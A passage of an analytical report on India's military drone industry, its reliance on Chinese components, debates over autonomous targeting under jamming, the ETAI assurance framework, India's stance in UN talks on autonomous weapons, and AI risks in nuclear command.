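Steady orders matter because a firm has to pay for its engineers and production line between contracts. Dawn's *India bars makers of military drones from using Chinese parts* (2023) reported that venture capitalists avoided military projects because of long lead times and the risk that orders would never come. The Carnegie Endowment advised India that same year to follow its start-up schemes with purchases, and its advice carries more weight than the companies' own because it does not sell drones. Experts in CNA's *'Nobody is going to help us'* (2026) still warned that unpredictable military orders could hold the industry back.

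Some in the industry want more than orders. Konark Rai, who runs the defence start-up Rudram Dynamics, told Krishnan that faster buying, testing and certification were critical, but that success would also depend on training, doctrine, protection against jamming and the ability to process huge amounts of data. A platoon with 100 new drones but only two trained operators, for example, would gain very little from them.

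### Chinese parts in Indian drones

The industry's greatest weakness is its supply chain. According to the federation's figures in Business Standard's *Indian Army buying Chinese-made drone components, says DFI president* (2026), Indian drones rely on imports, mostly from China, for 80–90% of their flight controllers, 90–95% of their satellite-navigation modules and 70–80% of their brushless motors. These figures cover Indian drones in general, so they do not measure how much of a typical Army drone is Indian. The federation also has a stake in the figures because it wants the government to support local parts.

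A flight controller, or autopilot, keeps a drone stable, works out its route and carries out the operator's commands. Hidden code in one could let an enemy take over the aircraft. In August 2024 an Indian Army drone crossed into Pakistani-held territory near Rajouri, and Pakistan recovered it. According to *Patented after 9 years, ‘desi’ drone brain waits for China copycat curbs* (Rana, 2026), the first explanation was a technical fault, but later reports blamed the hacking of the drone's Chinese-made autopilot.

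India banned Chinese parts from military drones in 2023. In February 2025 the Army cancelled three contracts for 400 logistics drones after finding such parts in them. Fulco, in *India Scraps Orders For 400 Military Drones With Chinese Components*, puts the contracts' value at $26.3 million and lists 200 medium-altitude, 100 heavyweight and 100 lightweight drones. Defensemirror's *Indian Army Scraps Drone Contracts with Domestic Firms over Chinese Components* (2025) adds that the Army signed the contracts with a Chennai company in 2023, under emergency rules, and that the drones were for use along the border with China. Firstpost credits The Times of India with the story, so these accounts may not be fully independent, but they agree on the main facts. Business Standard and Rana both treated the cancellation as established in late 2026.

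The Army has not followed its own rule consistently. The federation counted 689 government tenders since 2021 that specified Chinese drones or components, 580 of them from Army units, according to Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026). The number rose from 190 in 2025 to 355 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Shah told Business Standard that the tenders were small and mostly for training and assembly, but that units were asking for Chinese parts by name. Shah said private manufacturers cannot use Chinese parts because a government laboratory rejects any drone that contains them.

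Beijing can also stop selling drone parts to India. It has restricted exports of drone parts since September 2024 and of rare-earth magnets since April 2025, and on 18 November 2026 it extended the controls to autopilots, radios, motors and speed controllers. These dates come from a federation white paper, which *インドのドローン産業、重要部品の国産化を加速* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarises from a Business Standard report. China makes about 94% of the world's permanent magnets, which brushless motors need. Although motors cannot be used for spying, an Indian factory that runs out of them cannot replace the drones that the Army loses in a war.

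Some Indian firms say they have solved part of the problem. Zuppa, a Chennai company, told Rana that its autopilot contains no Chinese parts and that more than 500 of its drones reached the Army between January and April 2026. It also says it is the only Indian firm with its own secure autopilot system. But ideaForge says it has also developed its own electronic boards and software, according to Outlook Business' *Chips, Cameras, Code*. Both companies sell to the Army, and Zuppa wants the government to act against imported autopilots that it says infringe its patent, though no court has ruled on that claim.

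Strict rules also make equipment more expensive. A senior defence official quoted by Dawn in 2023 said that making it in India instead of buying it from China would cost 50% more. At that price, a fixed budget buys a third fewer drones. The blogger monkeylike, in *India's Drone Conundrum*, argues that requiring 100% Indian content deprives young companies of orders, and proposes allowing foreign parts where the security risk is low. That seems sensible for a propeller or a frame, though even a part that poses no security risk can be impossible to replace in wartime.

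### Do large orders build the foundations?

Advocates of speed expect orders to create the missing industry. They can cite The Core's *From parts to platforms*, which says emergency buying created immediate demand for small attack drones and loitering munitions. The Core counts 32 makers of first-person-view drones (which an operator steers through a video link), about 18 developers of loitering munitions and 20 suppliers of important parts such as autopilots and airframes. Manufacturers have also enlarged their factories with only the hope of orders, so signed contracts would probably bring more investment.

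People who want better foundations first can point to the 400 cancelled drones. The Army bought them under rules meant to save time, and lost about two years. *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army Border Operations* (Kumar, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the ministry was asking manufacturers for information about 2,715 logistics drones for the borders, a step that comes before any tender. The Army may have bought other logistics drones in the meantime, but three years after an urgent purchase it was still at an early stage of meeting much of its need.

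The import figures also suggest that demand alone is not enough. Carnegie wrote in 2023 that private Indian firms could not make the key components. India now has more than 600 makers of drones and parts, yet still imports most of its autopilots and motors. Many of these firms may be assembling other people's technology. *India wants a self-reliant military, but can its private defence firms deliver?* (Kathju, 2026) reports analysts' warnings that weak research spending keeps India dependent on foreign technology.

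The companies reply, fairly, that India has never placed orders on the scale they want. A share of ₹3,000 crore is too little to justify building a motor factory, and the government's 2021 subsidy scheme for drones and parts offered only ₹120 crore in total. It is unclear from the evidence whether ₹20,000 crore would be enough.

Money is more likely to fix some of these weaknesses than others. A large, reliable order could pay for Indian motors and autopilots, but it could not make the Army and Air Force share their records. It might even make sharing harder if a dozen suppliers delivered drones that stored video and positions in different formats. The ministry could prevent this cheaply by requiring a common format in every contract.

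It could also divide the order into batches. The Army would get some drones immediately for training and trials, and later batches would go only to firms that had replaced their Chinese autopilots, and then their motors. The draft procurement rules would help because they let the forces improve a product between batches. Those rules were due to take effect on 1 April 2026, but Rana reports that they are now expected in early 2027. A separate framework for keeping Chinese parts out of military drones, which the Army first submitted by July 2025, has also not yet been approved.

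## Why others want limits on autonomy, and what India has accepted

In July 2026 the Army's artillery arm was looking for a one-way attack drone that could reach targets 1,000 km away. According to The Week's *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big AI-powered weapon* (2026), its requirements included a speed of at least 400 km/h, a 25 kg warhead, AI-enabled targeting and the ability to work without GPS. People who want limits on autonomy worry about this kind of weapon because it may have to find its target where no operator can reach it by radio.

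"AI-enabled targeting" can mean different things. An officer might choose a particular radar station before launching a drone, with the software only matching the camera's view to a stored picture of the station during the final approach. Or the officer might choose an area and a type of target, and leave the software to find one and attack it. The drone is an autonomous weapon only in the second case.

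### How jamming weakens human approval

A jammer can drown out satellite-navigation signals because they are very weak by the time they reach a drone. The drone can still navigate by measuring its own movement and comparing the ground below with a stored map, without taking any decision away from the operator. Losing the radio link is worse, because the operator can no longer see the target or approve the strike.

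The Indian forces already plan for jamming. The Indian company SMPP has delivered 100 Agniveg attack drones, which have a range of 180 km, to the Army. The Week's *Peacekeeper-Agniveg* (2026) reports that in heavily jammed trials they had a circular error probable of under five metres, meaning at least half should land that close to the aim point. But these drones attack designated targets, so the trials are no evidence that software could choose a target well.

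The Navy wants a ship-launched drone that can fly 1,000 km and work without satellite navigation. According to The Week's *Indian warships could get 1,000-km strike drones* (2026), stations on land and at sea must be able to pass control of it to one another. The Navy therefore expects people to stay in contact with it for at least part of the flight.

At 400 km/h, the Army's drone would need two and a half hours to fly 1,000 km. The rocket launcher on our mountain road leaves after 20 minutes, so a person or the drone's software has to look for it again when the drone arrives. If jamming has cut the link, the drone can give up, hit the original coordinates or choose a target itself. Always giving up is safe, but it would let China defeat the whole fleet with jammers. This gives the Army a strong reason to let the software choose targets, even if its officers would prefer to approve every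 strike.

Suppose the software recognises 95% of rocket launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for them. In an area with five launchers and 1,000 lorries, it will flag about five launchers and ten lorries, so a drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags is about twice as likely to hit a lorry as a launcher. A human operator might catch the mistake, for example by noticing crates of apples on the back of the lorry.

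Other failures could be harder to contain. Commanders cannot recall a drone that has lost its link, even if the two governments agree to a ceasefire during its flight. Fifty drones running the same software may also make the same mistake, while 50 human operators would probably make different ones.

Supporters of autonomy reply that tired and frightened people make mistakes too. MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a brief from the think tank that worked on the ministry's autonomous weapons study, reports the Indian argument that such weapons may aim more precisely and so harm fewer civilians. This is plausible for a warship far from other traffic or a radar that reveals itself by transmitting, but much less so for trucks on a public road. The Army could allow autonomous attacks only on targets that are hard to confuse with anything civilian, which would keep some of the benefit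 of autonomy under jamming.

### What officers have promised

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a panel that included senior officers from all three services agreed that AI should not decide independently and that human oversight of critical decisions must remain central, according to Samvada World's *AI as India's Next Force Multiplier* (2026). The panel also wanted faster adoption and was enthusiastic about AI for surveillance, planning and autonomous systems.

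In June 2026 Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reported. A commander can remain responsible for a weapon without approving each of its attacks, as with a minefield, where the commander doesn't choose each victim.

So these assurances do not settle how the Army's drone should behave. If the critical decision is the launch, software could pick the target two hours later without breaking the officers' promise, but if it is the attack, the drone has to abort when it loses its link. The forces could make the promise much clearer by stating which decision they mean.

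### The ETAI framework

The forces have a framework for judging whether they can trust an AI system, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, and DRDO chairman Samir V. Kamat launched it on 17 October 2024. According to Gowri, it has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

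For our surveillance drone, reliability and robustness would mean still recognising trucks under snow or camouflage nets. Safety and security would mean protecting it from attempts to take it over or feed it false images. Transparency would let an investigator find out why it flagged a particular truck. Fairness might require testers to check that it does not treat one local community's vehicles as more suspicious than another's, and privacy would limit what the Army does with its footage of villages.

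ETAI is also risk-based, so systems whose mistakes could do more harm should get more scrutiny. Targeting software that could kill somebody should be examined more closely than a translation tool whose errors waste an analyst's time. MP-IDSA describes ETAI as a DRDO framework for assessing defence AI research and development, with human-in-the-loop safeguards and compliance with the law of war throughout a system's life. In principle, then, assessment starts when developers design the system and continues after the forces begin to use it.

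Neither Gowri nor MP-IDSA names an independent body that carries out these assessments or can stop a system that fails them. DRDO develops much of India's military AI, so it could end up assessing its own work.

Gowri mainly criticises Indian defence AI governance for lacking "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". Without penalties, a project team under pressure to deliver has less reason to delay a drone for another month of winter tests. Gowri contrasts India with the European Union, which has binding AI rules, and Brazil, which requires independent assessments of high-risk systems. Gowri concedes that these rules are not directly about military AI.

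The armed forces could reply that they need no new law, because officers must already obey orders and the ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails its tests. That would be a good answer if the ministry required an ETAI assessment for every relevant contract. Gowri also wants assessment to continue after deployment, and developers to add the situations they missed to the training data.

There is more evidence that India promotes ETAI than that its armed forces use it. India held an event in Geneva in June 2026 to present the framework to other countries. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, calls it an active effort to turn principles into institutional practice, but gives no example of a system that an assessment approved, changed or stopped. Publishing even one such case, with secret details removed, would make the framework much more convincing.

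### What India accepts in Geneva

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. India chaired the treaty's expert group on these weapons in 2017 and 2018. In March 2025 Indian diplomats told the group that India supports banning the use of lethal weapons that are fully autonomous and cannot comply with the law of war. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

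This concession is smaller than it sounds, because India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025) define such weapons very narrowly. The machine must identify, select and attack the target with no human in or on the loop at any step. A drone that attacks unless a supervisor stops it would therefore fall outside the rules, although it is an autonomous weapon under the broader definition. The ban would also add little to existing law, which already forbids attacks that cannot meet its requirements.

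India wants the rules to cover only how countries use these weapons. It argued that duties at the design stage would stigmatise the technology and slow research. It asked the group to replace "human control" with "human judgement", and to treat limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation as options for states to apply "where appropriate and feasible". It was willing to mention traceability and explainability, which help people find out why a machine acted as it did, but only as things states are encouraged to consider. At home, transparency is one of ETAI's five principles.

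Six months later, India indicated that it might accept little human involvement during an attack. The group was considering the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a statement on 2 September 2025, India said that this did not imply continuous human involvement, and that decisions during design, programming and mission planning should be able to satisfy it. Türkiye has also said that the group's text should not require constant direct human control, according to a UN transcript.

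Under India's reading, an officer could limit the Army's drone to one valley, one type of launcher and a two-hour window, and then let it attack without further approval. This has some precedent, because armies already fire missiles that nobody can recall. But unlike an officer who fires a missile at a bridge and knows what is at the coordinates, the officer who launches this drone knows only what its software will look for, and has to trust that it won't mistake a school bus for a launcher.

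### The votes in New York

India's votes at the UN have moved towards acceptance. On 1 November 2023, in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023).

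India abstained in the 2024 UN vote on autonomous weapons, as did China, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In its explanation of vote, India objected that parallel talks would duplicate the CCW's work and opposed references to human rights law and international criminal law.

On 6 November 2025 India voted for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, which the committee adopted by 156 votes to 5. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarises the text as a call for the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In their 2025 explanation of the vote, Indian diplomats thanked the sponsors for accommodating their concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum, so India's change of vote was partly due to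 a change in the text. India still abstained on a paragraph about human rights law. That month it also supported a separate resolution on military AI, but its accompanying 2025 statement rejected any human rights obligations in armed conflict.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to be about the October 2026 vote, but the total does not show how India voted.

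### Two more years of talks

In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted the CCW's review conference that November to start negotiating a binding ban (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

They did not get it. After talks that ran overnight into 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says that the text avoided the word "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument's legal force is still undecided, and any member can block it.

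The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the next stage should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). India had proposed much the same division in March 2025. The outcome also keeps the talks in the CCW, where India can veto any text.

On the conference's opening day, the Austrian newspaper Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) named India with the United States, Russia and Israel as blocking binding rules. The article appeared before the final bargaining, so it doesn't show what India's delegates did there. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker deal to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

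Countries that want a treaty may now pursue one outside the current talks, as others did when they banned cluster munitions. Rauf expects their choice to depend on whether the talks produce anything meaningful in the next two years. India would probably stay out of such a treaty. It has long opposed moving the talks, and Ambassador Singh warned in June that competing sets of rules could fragment the talks.

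### Is India keeping its options open?

Critics can make a strong case that it is. India supports a ban that covers few weapons, resists rules on developing them and would let planning count as human control. The defence ministry has also listed lethal autonomous weapons among its research areas. MP-IDSA hardly disputes this, arguing that China's modernisation and Pakistan's nuclear arsenal give India good reason to keep "full technological flexibility". It compares India's stance with its refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

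India says it wants a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Its record partly supports this. It joined the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, which apply equally to every member, and it accepts the CCW's rules on mines even though it rejects a total ban.

India's best argument against a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for stocks of nerve gas, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for human approval before attacking, and a technician could change that in minutes. India might keep its promise and then face Chinese or Pakistani drones that had been changed to attack without approval. MP-IDSA lists both countries among the supporters of a ban, but India would have little way to check that they complied.

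This is a good reason to be wary of a treaty, but India can still set its own limits. The Army could require human approval for attacks on vehicles in populated areas while remaining free to let machines shoot down incoming drones without it. It would lose little if China refused to do the same. MP-IDSA has doubts about binding rules, but it also wants meaningful human-in-the-loop controls in Indian prototypes.

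### AI and nuclear risk

India, Pakistan and China all have nuclear weapons, so a mistake with military AI could have consequences far beyond the target. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders would decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. The vote was 118 to 9, according to the UN. Ballawar, formerly associated with the policy planning division of India's foreign ministry, summarises the dangers the resolution lists as excessive trust in machines, technical faults, cyberattacks and less time to decide.

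Suppose during a crisis, software in Delhi reports that Pakistani missile launchers are leaving their bases and rates an attack as 90% likely. The launchers might instead be dispersing because Pakistan fears an Indian strike. An officer who has seen the software get 50 routine warnings right may not look for that explanation. Researchers call this tendency to trust software too much automation bias. The 90% estimate is also less reliable than it seems, because no developer has data from a real nuclear attack by Pakistan.

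A missile could cross the border within minutes, so leaders would have little time to question the warning. India's policy of never using nuclear weapons first lowers the risk that it would answer a false alarm with a nuclear strike. But India could still put its forces on alert or attack Pakistan's launchers with conventional weapons. Pakistan, which has made no such promise, might then fear that it was about to lose its nuclear forces.

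Conventional drones could add to that fear. A 25 kg warhead might disable a launcher on a road, though it would not destroy a missile in a deep bunker. If Pakistani commanders believed Indian software could find their launchers and hundreds of cheap drones could reach them, they might move or arm their missiles earlier in a crisis. A jammed drone might even mistake a nuclear launcher for an ordinary one and attack it, and Pakistan could not know that nobody in Delhi had chosen the target. India has a similar reason to worry about Chinese AI, because India's no-first-use policy works only if enough of its weapons survive an attack.

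Better warning could also calm a crisis. Software that compares radar tracks with satellite images might show that a supposed missile was an aircraft, or that Pakistani launchers were still in their garages. If it does this in two minutes instead of ten, leaders have eight more minutes to think or telephone Islamabad, unless they use the speed to respond sooner. Ballawar notes that India has long called for countries to take nuclear weapons off high alert, which would give leaders more time even if the software was wrong.

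India abstained on the resolution. Explaining India's votes on nuclear resolutions in 2025, its diplomats said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that AI could improve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), that countries did not yet agree on what the main concepts meant, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the commitment to human decisions in February 2026.

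Ballawar interprets the abstention as a demand for rules that take account of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That fits India's usual diplomacy, though India did not mention the point when it explained its vote. The complaint about stigma is less persuasive because, on Ballawar's account, the resolution accepts that AI can help with verification and monitoring.

The resolution also urges governments to publish policies that keep human oversight central to nuclear decisions. India may be reluctant to reveal how its nuclear command works, but its commitment covers only the final decision. A leader could honour it while relying on software to identify the attack, estimate its size and recommend a response.
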